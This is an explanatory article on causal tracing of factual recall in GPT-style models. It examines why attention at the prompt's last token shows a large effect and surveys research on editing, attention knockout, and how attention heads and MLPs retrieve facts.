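# Late attention at the last token in causal tracing of factual recall

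## What is causal tracing, and what does it measure?

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal values of a language model carry the information behind a given prediction. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (2022) to study factual recall, such as how a GPT-style model gives "Seattle" a high probability after the text "The Space Needle is in downtown". The method damages the model's representation of the Space Needle, restores a small part of the undamaged computation, and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

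In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest effects appeared at an early site in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name, and a late site in the upper layers, at the end of the prompt. The early site became well known, partly because Meng and colleagues based a fact-editing technique on it. They called the late site "unsurprising" and moved on. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the project page for the paper's final version, describes attention there as bringing the information to the end of the computation, where the model can predict the word. How surprising the late site should be depends on what causal tracing can detect there, which follows partly from the transformer's architecture.

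### The grid of tokens and layers

Each fact in these experiments has a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (located in) and an attribute (Seattle). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to predict the attribute.

A GPT model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The Space Needle is in downtown" makes seven tokens, because "Needle" splits into "Need" and "le". The last subject token is "le", and the last token of the prompt is "downtown". Each token starts as a vector of numbers, its embedding, and each layer of the model (GPT-2 XL has 48) revises that vector in turn. The vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state. The hidden states form a grid with tokens along one side and layers along the other, which for this prompt in GPT-2 XL has 7 × 48 = 336 cells.

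One equation describes how a cell follows from the cell before it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of that layer's attention part, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of its MLP part, a small neural network. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to token $i$ and to every token before it, forms a weighted sum of their transformed vectors, and adds the result to the vector of token $i$. The MLP part takes in only the vector of token $i$. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) therefore describe attention as the communication between tokens in their course notes, *Formulation*. This communication runs only from earlier tokens to later ones.

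Layers add to the vector and never replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress this point: at any depth, a token's vector is simply its embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. For the last token, $T$, after the final layer, $L$, that gives

$$h_T^{(L)} = h_T^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_T^{(l)} + m_T^{(l)}\right)$$

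In GPT-2 XL the sum has 97 terms: one embedding, 48 attention outputs and 48 MLP outputs. To predict the next word, the model rescales this vector, compares it with every entry in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. It doesn't use the final states of the other six tokens for this prediction. Since the embedding of "downtown" contains nothing about the Space Needle, the information that leads to "Seattle" has to reach the last token through attention.

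### Three runs of the same prompt

Causal tracing compares three passes through the model.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the ordinary prompt. The experimenter stores the internal values and notes the probability of the right answer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens. The standard deviation of the noise is three times that of token embeddings across a body of text. The other tokens keep their normal embeddings.
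3. In the restored run, the same noise goes in again, but at one chosen token and layer the experimenter overwrites the damaged value with the stored clean one. The model then computes everything downstream of that point as usual, from a mixture of clean and damaged values.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the same three passes but calls the method activation patching. This broader term also covers damaging a prompt by swapping its subject for a similar one.

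Two differences in probability summarise the outcome. Write $o$ for the right answer, $P[o]$ for its probability in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ for its probability when the experimenter has restored the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\text{indirect effect of } h_i^{(l)} = P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

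The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect is the part of that drop recovered by restoring one value. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) divides the indirect effect by the total effect, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. This makes prompts easier to compare, because the model is far more confident about some facts than others.

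Meng and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly, with ten noise samples for each. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean runs and 8.47 percent in the corrupted ones, for an average total effect of about 18.5 percentage points. Average indirect effects should be compared with that total rather than with 100. When Meng and colleagues used noise of one standard deviation instead of three, the total effect was so small that they could hardly make out the indirect effects.

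The noise leaves some of the information about the answer intact. Arora (2023), in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, repeated the Space Needle example in GPT-2 XL. The probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.976 in the clean run to 0.026 in the corrupted run. But the other leading candidates in the corrupted run included "Toronto", "Chicago", "Houston" and "Atlanta", along with "Los" and "San", which begin the names of several American cities. The noise removed the information about which city, but the word "downtown" was undamaged and the model still favoured cities. A part of the network that raises the probability of city names in general does much the same thing in both runs, so restoring it has little effect, even if the model needs it to answer correctly.

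### The Eiffel Tower, step by step

For the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", GPT-2 XL gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.93. Adding noise to the three tokens that make up "Eiffel" lowers the probability to about 0.1, so the total effect is 0.83.

Suppose the experimenter wants to test the hidden state of the last piece of "Eiffel" after layer 15. In the restored run, the experimenter adds noise to the name's embeddings, so the first 15 layers work with damaged vectors. After layer 15, the experimenter replaces the vector for this single token with the clean one. The other two pieces of the name stay damaged, as do the states of "tower", "is" and the rest, to the extent that attention has already passed the damage to them. From layer 16 upward, attention at later tokens can use one clean vector for the name.

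If the probability of "Paris" then rose to 0.6 (an invented figure), the indirect effect would be 0.5, or about 60 percent of the total effect. The clean vector at that spot would have contained enough information about the Eiffel Tower for the remaining layers to recover most of the answer. Restoration tests whether a value is sufficient when the rest of the run is damaged. It doesn't show that the model needs that value, since the same information might also be available elsewhere in an undamaged run.

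A result of zero is harder to interpret. The vector may have held nothing useful, or it may have held the full answer but been restored at layer 15, after the layers that would have moved the answer to the end of the prompt.

For some cells the outcome is clear in advance:

- "The" comes before "Eiffel", and attention never moves information backwards. Its hidden states are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring them changes nothing at all.
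- The final "of" after layer 1 has had one chance to pick up damage. Restoring it there should do little, because 47 more layers of attention can still bring damaged information in.
- The final "of" after layer 48 is the vector that determines the prediction. Restoring it returns "Paris" to exactly 0.93.

The experimenter repeats the restored run for every cell and colours the grid by the result, producing the heatmap in which the two sites appear. Arora's replication does this for all 336 cells of the Space Needle prompt, then again for MLP outputs and again for attention outputs, a total of 1,008 restored runs for one fact.

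### Why ten layers at a time

A hidden state combines attention and MLP outputs, so a large effect at a cell shows that useful information was present, but not whether attention, an MLP layer or both put it there. To separate them, Meng and colleagues ran the two extra sweeps, restoring only the attention outputs, $a_i^{(l)}$, in one and only the MLP outputs, $m_i^{(l)}$, in the other.

Restoring one such output at a time generally had negligible effects, which the sum above helps explain. The hidden state after layer 30 is the sum of 61 terms, and restoring it repairs all of them. Restoring only the attention output of layer 30 repairs one term and leaves the other 60 as they were. If several layers each contribute a modest share of the information about Paris, restoring just one layer's contribution will not change the probability much. Meng and colleagues concluded that the decisive information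 builds up across layers.

They therefore restored ten neighbouring layers together. For a window centred on layer $l$, they put back the clean outputs from layer $l-4$ to layer $l+5$, all at the same token, and plotted the result at layer $l$. A point at layer 20 on an attention curve describes layers 16 to 25 jointly, and doesn't show whether the effect came mostly from one of them or evenly from all ten. The window is cut short near the top of the network, so a point at the last layer covers only five layers. These curves are coarser than the heatmaps of hidden states, where each cell represents one vector. Zhang and Nanda later questioned whether such windows exaggerate the peaks.

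### What has to happen at the last token

The hidden states in the top layers of the last token will always show large effects. The prediction depends only on $h_T^{(L)}$, so the indirect effect of restoring it equals the total effect for any prompt and any fact. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this. The guarantee weakens one or two layers below, because the remaining attention layers can still bring in damaged information, but so few layers remain that they can bring in little. A bright stripe at the end of the last token's row would appear in practically any transformer, so we can learn nothing about factual recall from its presence alone. The layer where the stripe begins is informative, because it marks the depth by which the last token has received the information needed for the prediction.

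Attention outputs are a different matter. Suppose the experimenter restores the last token's attention outputs in every layer above layer $k$, up to the top. Let a tilde mark values in this restored run, an asterisk values in the corrupted run, and plain letters values in the clean run. Subtracting one sum from the other, the attention terms cancel, and the final vector still misses its clean value by

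$$\tilde h_T^{(L)} - h_T^{(L)} = \left(h_{*T}^{(k)} - h_T^{(k)}\right) + \sum_{l=k+1}^{L}\left(\tilde m_T^{(l)} - m_T^{(l)}\right)$$

The first bracket is the damage that had already reached the last token by layer $k$. The sum is the damage from the MLP layers above, whose input is still partly damaged. The architecture doesn't guarantee that either term is small.

A large effect for attention in the upper layers is an observation about GPT-2 XL, because causal tracing would not find one in every possible transformer. In one model, attention could carry the identity of the Eiffel Tower to the word "of" by layer 10, and the MLP layers at "of" could work out "Paris" over the next 38 layers. Restoring the final hidden state would bring the answer back completely, but restoring the upper attention outputs would do almost nothing, because attention would already have moved the information in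 earlier layers. In another model, the information could reach "of" at layer 30, and restoring the upper attention outputs would recover a good deal of the answer.

Another guarantee limits how much that observation shows. Restoring the last token's attention outputs in all 48 layers would bring the answer back in full. The noise never touches the embedding of the last token, "of". With a clean embedding and a clean attention output, the MLP in layer 1 also produces a clean output, and the same holds for every later layer. So whenever the subject ends before the prompt does, attention at the last token must carry the missing information at some depth, and causal tracing can show which depth.

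Causal tracing cannot show in what form the information reaches the last token. The probability of "Paris" can rise by the same amount whether the attention output already represents "Paris" or contains facts about the Eiffel Tower from which later MLP layers derive "Paris".

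## What did causal tracing find at the last token?

In GPT-2 XL, the attention outputs with the largest effect at the last token lay about two-thirds of the way up the network. When Meng and colleagues restored ten layers of them, centred on layer 32, the average probability of the right answer rose from 8.47 percent in the corrupted runs to 16.5 percent. The clean runs averaged 27.0 percent. Restoring ten MLP outputs at the last subject token, centred on layer 17, raised the probability to 15.0 percent. Subtracting the corrupted figure gives the indirect effects:

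| Restored values | Token | Centre of window | Indirect effect (points) | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | last token | layer 32 | 8.0 | 43% |
| MLP outputs | last subject token | layer 17 | 6.5 | 35% |
| Attention outputs | last subject token | – | 1.6 | 9% |

The late site is less famous than the early one but has the larger average peak. The two sites' shares can overlap, because the same information can pass through the early site and then the late one, and restoring it at either point recovers part of the answer.

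Layer numbers here start at 0, so layer 32 is the 33rd of 48. Its window covers layers 28 to 37, and the window for the early MLPs covers layers 13 to 22. The windows don't overlap, so the order (MLPs at the subject, then attention at the last token) doesn't depend on where in each window the effect is concentrated.

### How much the average hides

The ranking of the two sites depends on how the results are averaged. The table uses the same window for every prompt. When Meng and colleagues instead took the best window for each prompt, MLP outputs raised the probability to 23.6 percent on average, close to the clean level, while attention outputs raised it to only 19.4 percent. These are indirect effects of about 15.1 and 10.9 points, which reverses the order in the table.

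Late attention therefore keeps about three-quarters of its best effect when all prompts share one window, while the MLPs keep less than half of theirs. Some of the loss is an artefact, since picking the highest of many noisy values inflates the best effect. But the location of the useful MLP outputs also seems to vary more from prompt to prompt. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was "Mitsubishi"; for "Windows Media Player", it was "Windows". An average at the last subject token misses such cases. For late attention, the relevant position is always the last token of the prompt, because all the missing information has to arrive there.

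The prompt's wording can also affect tracing results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing and editing facts, reports that tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the sentence led up to "Paris".

### GPT-J and GPT-NeoX

Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters, 44 layers). They used the same prompts, dropped those where the larger model would have given a different answer, and adjusted the noise to the size of each model's embeddings. The curves were shaped much like those for GPT-2 XL, with MLPs having a large role at the last subject token and attention dominating at the last token.

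In GPT-NeoX, attention layers with strong effects appeared earlier than in the GPT-2 models. In both larger models, attention in the first few layers also mattered more at the last subject token. To explain this, Meng and colleagues suggest that attention weights may store more of the facts in these models, or that a network with fewer layers may have to gather the pieces of a name within a layer or two.

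### Was the late site unsurprising?

Meng and colleagues called the late site unsurprising in reference to the hidden states just before the prediction, which show strong effects in any transformer. But the architecture doesn't guarantee the attention peak, whose window ends ten layers below the top of the network.

Researchers could still have expected attention to matter at some depth, and Elhage and colleagues had already described attention heads that copy information between tokens. The depth was harder to predict, and a later replication in GPT-2 XL suggests that it varies with what the model has to recall.

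The replication used about 40 handwritten prompts and, in nearly all of them, added noise to a single token. It then compared hidden states at that token with hidden states at the last token, looking for the layers where restoring the first stopped helping and restoring the second began to help. This handover marks the depth at which attention moves the information across. It came at different depths for three kinds of prompt:

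- around layers 7 to 13 for memorised strings such as ".co.uk" or the digits of pi
- around layers 15 to 22 for stock English phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia"
- around layers 25 to 35 for facts, such as the capital of Wales.

The range for facts overlaps heavily with the window of layers 28 to 37 in the larger experiment. The memorised strings showed a different range, which suggests that the last token doesn't always collect its information at the same depth. One possible explanation is that the subject's vector has to pass through more layers before it contains the fact, whereas the continuation of a familiar string is available almost at once.

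Other explanations are possible. The factual prompts had more tokens between the noised token and the end, although this distance made little difference in a few spot checks. They were also harder for the model, which is difficult to control for because memorised strings are nearly always easy for a model. The noise was about five times as strong as in the original experiment. Moderate changes to its strength left the pattern intact, but at the original strength some restorations lowered the probability of the right answer, which distorted the comparison. With so few prompts, the order of the three groups is more believable than the exact layers.

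### The copying hypothesis

Meng and colleagues proposed one account of factual recall to explain both sites. In this account, as the model processes the last token of "Space Needle", the middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add memorized properties to it over several layers. Attention in the upper layers then copies the accumulated information to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts "Seattle".

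To test the MLP half of the account, they restored a clean hidden state at a subject token but froze that token's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Clean states from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept nearly all of it. This suggests that the middle MLPs must process a subject's vector from the lower layers before it becomes useful, and that this processing is complete by the higher layers. Freezing attention in the same way produced no comparable gap.

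In that last result, the freezing applied to the subject token, where the model builds up its information about the subject. Attention at the last token still worked normally, so the result isn't evidence against its role there. If the experimenter had frozen the last token's attention outputs at their corrupted values in every layer, nothing restored at the subject token could have reached the prediction, and every indirect effect at the subject token would have been exactly zero.

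The freezing test is evidence that MLPs do something essential at the subject, and the late peak is evidence that attention brings the result to the end of the prompt. Neither shows that attention "copies" the result. Attention might carry over everything in the subject's vector, or it might extract only the city, as some later experiments suggest.

### Editing the two sites

Meng and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing each site. They reasoned that if MLPs store the fact and late attention only reads it out, editing an MLP should change what the model treats as true of the subject, while editing late attention should change only which words the model produces after a particular prompt.

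For the MLP they used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), their fact-editing technique. It treats one weight matrix $W$ in the MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k_*$ is a vector that identifies the subject at its last token, and the value $v_*$ is an output that makes the model predict the new answer. ROME then replaces the matrix with

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and $\Lambda$ is the vector that makes $\hat W k_* = v_*$ hold exactly. The update gives the subject its new value and disturbs the other keys as little as possible. Meng and colleagues applied it at layer 18, near the centre of the MLP peak.

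The attention edit, called AttnEdit, fine-tunes the query, key and value weights of every head in layer 33, near the centre of the attention peak. Query and key weights determine which tokens a head attends to, and value weights determine what it passes on. To limit damage to other facts, AttnEdit keeps every weight within 0.001 of its original value.

Both methods could make GPT-2 XL complete the original prompt by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they differed on other prompts. Given a prompt about what the Eiffel Tower is, the model edited with ROME described it as the symbol of Rome, while the model edited with AttnEdit described it as a symbol of France. When a sentence began by saying what stood across from the tower, the ROME version continued with St. Peter's Basilica, and the AttnEdit version placed the Eiffel Tower across from itself. Meng and colleagues took this as support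 for their view that recall happens in the MLPs and word prediction in late attention.

### Place or method?

The comparison between AttnEdit and ROME changes both where the edit is made and how it is made. ROME optimises a value to produce the new answer after a variety of random opening texts, so its objective includes some ability to generalise. AttnEdit uses constrained fine-tuning, which has no such step.

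Results from the same paper show how much the method matters. Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned MLP weights in GPT-2 XL, with and without a limit on how far each weight could move. The scores below are percentages of test cases. A neighbouring subject is one that shares the old answer, as the Louvre does with the Eiffel Tower.

| Edit | New answer preferred on the edited prompt | New answer preferred on paraphrases | Old answer preferred for neighbouring subjects |
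|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning, MLP | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning, MLP | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME, MLP | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Constrained fine-tuning of an MLP layer taught the model the edited sentence almost every time but carried over to fewer than half of the paraphrases. AttnEdit failed in much the same way, but this failure was in the part of the network that is supposed to store the fact. AttnEdit's failure is therefore weak evidence about late attention, although the comparison isn't a perfect control because the fine-tuning was at a different layer (layer 0).

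A better comparison would hold the method fixed and vary only where the edit is made. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) did something close to this with MEND, which trains small auxiliary networks to turn a single correction into a weight change. In the last three blocks of GPT-J, edits succeeded at a rate of 0.88 for MLP weights and 0.54 for attention weights. For GPT-Neo, the rates were 0.81 and 0.73. MLPs look easier to edit, but the task was to change passages of generated text, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that MLPs may have the advantage simply because they contain most of the model's parameters.

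*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) gives another possible reason. Attention writes to a token a mixture of what it reads from other tokens, so an editor can't keep an association installed there local. This would make attention harder to edit, but it leaves open what attention does with a fact during recall.

More recent work shows that interventions on attention can generalise. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) adjusted the attention outputs of GPT-2 XL while the model ran, without changing its weights. With adjustments in layers 15 to 40, the new fact carried over to paraphrases at a rate of 0.79 to 0.84, depending on the settings. Adjusting MLP outputs in the same way gave a rate of about 0.03. They fitted both kinds of adjustment on paraphrases of each prompt, which made generalisation easier.

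Their single-layer tests may be the most relevant to AttnEdit. Adjusting attention outputs at layer 30 alone changed the answer on only about 1 percent of the edited prompts. This fits with the tracing experiment, where restoring one attention output at a time had almost no effect. If the effect of late attention is spread across many layers, an edit to layer 33 alone was unlikely to work well.

Cao and colleagues also examined models after successful edits by several methods, including ROME. Although ROME changes an MLP, most of the added support for the new answer at the last token came from middle and late attention. The copying hypothesis predicts this, but the same result would occur if attention selected the new answer from a richer set of information.

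### What a successful edit says about location

A more general problem with using edits to check a tracing result is that edit success was almost unrelated to the tracing effect when Hase and colleagues compared the two, fact by fact, for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, ROME should work better at layers with a large tracing effect. But the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default in this model, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

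Part of the reason is that ROME works at almost every layer, with an average score above 96 percent at all the layers Hase and colleagues tried except the last. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. They conclude that finding where a running model carries the information, as tracing does, is different from finding where an intervention can change the output, as editing does.

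This doesn't contradict the averages in the original paper, where ROME edits worked best in the middle layers at the last subject token. Tracing and editing can agree on average even when tracing fails to predict the best layer to edit for a given fact. That agreement may also vary by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, found that tracing and editing results had a correlation across layers of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

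Hase and colleagues traced and edited only MLP layers, and they caution against extending their conclusions beyond that setting, so applying them to AttnEdit is an inference, though a natural one. The closest direct test involves a different behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, edited attention heads in Alpaca-7B to make its answers more truthful. With a simple editing method, 16 heads chosen because their activations distinguished true from false answers worked far better than 16 random heads. When Wang and Veitch optimised the edits instead, the random heads often did just as well. The chosen heads had seemed important because the simple method was weak. The same may be true of the layer edited by AttnEdit, which also uses a simple method.

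## Does late attention copy the fact or retrieve it?

Neither tracing nor editing shows what late attention brings to the last token. According to the copying hypothesis, it copies what the MLP layers have already computed at the subject. It could instead select one of the many attributes in the subject's vector, or retrieve the attribute from its own weights. It could also bring little more than the subject's name, from which MLP layers at the last token would derive the answer.

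### Blocking attention to the subject

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly. They introduced attention knockout, which stops one token from attending to another in chosen layers. An attention head computes a score for every pair of tokens, adds a mask, and turns the result into weights that sum to one:

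$$A = \text{softmax}(S + M)$$

The mask $M$ is normally $-\infty$ for tokens that come later in the text and 0 for the rest. Attention knockout stops the last token from attending to "Eiffel" by also setting the entries for the name's tokens to $-\infty$ in every head of the chosen layers. Their attention weights become exactly zero, and the weights on the other tokens grow so that the total is still 1.

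Geva and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to earlier tokens across nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent of its original value. Blocking attention to the other earlier tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So the last token seems to receive the relation first and the subject second. The order was the same in prompts that arranged subject and relation differently.

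Causal tracing had shown that late attention outputs are enough to recover part of the answer in a damaged run, and knockout shows that an undamaged model also relies on them. Knockout can understate this reliance, because information about the subject may already have reached the last token before the blocked layers, or may reach it indirectly through the words in between.

### Reading attention outputs as words

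To find out what the subject's tokens contribute, Geva and colleagues translated internal vectors into words. Their method, vocabulary readout, takes the matrix $E$ that normally scores every vocabulary entry from the final vector and applies it to a vector from inside the network. For the attention output of layer $l$ at the last token, the best-supported word is

$$t' = \arg\max_v \left(E\,a_T^{(l)}\right)_v$$

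They counted an extraction when this word was also the model's final prediction. In GPT-2 XL, attention produced an extraction in at least one layer for 68.2 percent of the queries, compared with 31.3 percent for the MLP layers at the last token. The extractions occurred in the same upper layers where knockout did the most damage. Blocking attention to the subject reduced attention's extraction rate to 30.2 percent, and blocking attention to the relation tokens reduced it to 31.5 percent, so extraction usually depends on both.

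In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 top-ranked words in the vector at the last subject token were related to the subject, judging by Wikipedia paragraphs about it. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". When attention extracted an answer, that answer ranked first in the attention output but only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000.

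This is good evidence against the simplest form of copying, in which the last token receives the subject's vector more or less unchanged. It doesn't show that the answer was missing from the subject's vector, because vocabulary readout detects only information in the directions the model uses for output. The vector could represent "Paris" in some other direction, and an attention head could convert it to an output direction.

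### Do the heads store facts?

Geva and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that attention heads hold facts in their own weights. Each head transforms the vectors it attends to with a fixed matrix, $W_{VO}$. Placing the vocabulary matrix on both sides gives a table with a score for every pair of vocabulary entries:

$$G = E\,W_{VO}\,E^{\top}$$

The row for a subject token shows which words the head promotes when it attends to that token's bare embedding. For 30.2 percent of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, at least one head had the right answer among the top ten words in the row for one of the subject's tokens. The matches in GPT-2 XL involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the most frequently matched heads encoded hundreds of pairs each.

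*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) extended this kind of analysis to 20 relations and six models, and tested whether the heads matter by switching them off. Switching off the heads that mapped countries to capitals cut a model's accuracy on capitals from 0.97 to 0.00, while switching off random heads left it at 0.95. Switching off the capital heads hardly changed accuracy on unrelated control tasks, so the damage was specific.

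These results show that certain heads are needed to produce capitals, but a head can pass both tests without storing a single capital. Suppose that each subject's vector consists of blocks, one for each relation:

$$x_s = \left(u_{\text{city}(s)},\; u_{\text{country}(s)},\; u_{\text{builder}(s)},\; \dots\right)$$

A "city" head could pass on the first block and discard the others. Its table $G$ would contain the correct city for every subject, and removing the head would destroy the model's ability to name cities. But the head's weights would be the same if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, because the fact is in $x_s$.

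Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact about $N$ subjects and $R$ relations in this way, using $R$ attention heads and no MLP. The size of each head grows only with $\log N$, too slowly for it to hold a separate entry for every subject. They also trained small models in which an MLP selected the answer. When they froze the MLP and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded different facts, it selected the new answers.

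As Ravfogel and colleagues note, earlier theoretical work showed that a one-layer transformer with random embeddings can also store all its facts in its attention weights. A random embedding contains no attributes for attention to select, so the weights have to supply them.

In real models, several findings suggest that late attention selects or translates facts rather than storing them, at least for many facts. When Geva and colleagues gave late attention the subject's vectors from early layers, the extraction rate fell by up to half, so the heads depend on what the lower layers add to the subject. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) cites evidence that, for many relations, an approximately linear transformation of the vector at the subject's last token is enough to recover the attribute, and a head's $W_{VO}$ is also a linear transformation.

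In Cao and colleagues' experiments, some attention heads supported the new answer after a ROME edit. The edit had not changed these heads' weights, so they could not have stored the new association. However, ROME may find an MLP output that the heads can translate even if they handle ordinary facts differently.

### Partial evidence from several heads

In Geva and colleagues' account, the model uses the relation at the last token to retrieve the right attribute from the subject's vector. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less selective process, mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8B. They measured how much each component's output at the last token directly raised the score of each possible answer. Because an attention head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, they could also measure the subject's and the relation's contributions to it separately.

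They called a head a subject head if the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much to the correct answer as the relation's tokens, and a relation head if the reverse was true. The heads in between were mixed heads. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the components made these contributions:

| Component at the last token | Words it supports | Share of the right answer's score, all prompts |
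|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "basketball", "NBA" | 18% |
| Relation heads | "games", "soccer", "tennis", "football" | 24% |
| Mixed heads | "basketball", "games", "sports" | 27% |
| MLP layers | many different sports | 30% |

The strongest relation head for this prompt ranked "basketball" below soccer, tennis and football, and also supported "violin" and "ballet". It promoted things that people play, largely regardless of the subject. One of the mixed heads shows how the sum works. From the relation's tokens, it added 1.08 to the score of "games" and 1.03 to "basketball". From the subject's tokens, it added another 0.40 to "basketball", for a total of 1.43, compared with 1.35 for "games".

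Subject heads can also support attributes from the wrong relation. On a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, one subject head still adds support for "basketball". Another supports "USA", and the relation heads support countries in general. "USA" therefore receives support from both kinds of head, while "basketball" receives it mostly from subject heads. The unwanted contributions remain visible in the output. For the Eiffel Tower's country, the model's top three predictions were "France", "Belgium" (another country) and "Paris" (another fact about the tower).

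Chughtai and colleagues found heads that attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for something those heads could supply, as the query account predicts. But there were only a handful, all for attributes related to countries. Finding so few doesn't conflict with the extraction rate of 68.2 percent, because Geva and colleagues read out the combined output of all the heads in a layer. That sum can favour the right answer even if few of the heads do individually.

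The shares in the table don't measure how much each component helps choose the answer. An MLP layer that adds the same amount to every sport raises the score of "basketball" but not relative to "tennis". Chughtai and colleagues found that the last-token MLPs behaved much like this, boosting the relation's possible answers without favouring the correct one. The subject heads' importance also varied by relation, as removing their direct contribution raised the model's loss by 17 percent for sports but by 250 percent for the countries of landmarks. The study used 106 handwritten prompts and somewhat arbitrary boundaries between the head types, so it gives better evidence that the different contributions exist than of how large they are.

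The heads' roles also changed with model size. In Pythia-6.9B, one relation head supported "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's tokens. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped those tokens from attending to the subject, the head again supported the same sports for everyone. The relation's tokens had already collected information about the player, and the head passed it on. Blocking only the last token's direct attention to the subject would have left this route open.

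Attention also plays a large role in conveying the relation in newer models. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify the relation from the internal vectors of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, taken just before the model named the second entity in a sentence. Classifiers choosing among five relations were 90 to 91 percent accurate when given the attention heads' separate outputs. They were 75 to 87 percent accurate when given the combined attention vector, so adding the heads together makes the relation harder to identify. Accuracy was about 65 percent using only what each head took from the subject's last token, so most of the usable information about the relation came from other tokens, as it would with relation heads. But Popovič and Färber point out that their analysis explains the classifier's decisions,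 and the language model may not use the same information.

A relation head and a subject head can in principle be enough to produce the correct attribute. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a one-layer model without MLPs in which these two heads do so together.

### When MLP layers finish the job

In some cases, late attention appears to bring the subject's name to the last token, where an MLP layer then turns it into the answer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave GPT-2 Medium one example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. Vocabulary readout at the last token gave "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onward, and the change came from layer 19's MLP output.

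They then took the MLP output that had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and inserted it into unrelated runs, where the prompts were repeated strings of random words ending in a country's name, such as "China". Nothing in these prompts suggested capitals. The inserted vector moved the correct capital, such as "Beijing" for "China", from about tenth place to third on average, and to first place in 21.3 percent of cases.

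This leaves an important part of the work to attention. Let $x$ be the last token's vector before the MLP output $o$ arrives, and let $e_v$ be the output direction for word $v$. Ignoring normalisation and later layers, the lead of "Warsaw" over "Beijing" is

$$(x + o)\cdot(e_{\text{Warsaw}} - e_{\text{Beijing}}) = x\cdot(e_{\text{Warsaw}} - e_{\text{Beijing}}) + o\cdot(e_{\text{Warsaw}} - e_{\text{Beijing}})$$

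If $o$ is the same for both countries, so is the last term. Whatever makes the model predict "Warsaw" for Poland and "Beijing" for China must then come from $x$, which received its information about the country through attention. The MLP output can favour capitals over countries, but it can't make the choice of capital depend on the country. This fits Chughtai and colleagues' finding that last-token MLPs support a whole category of answers.

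Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as countries and capitals. Most examples used in causal tracing involve relations that aren't one-to-one, since many landmarks share a city and many athletes share a sport. The effect on capitals was also weaker in GPT-J.

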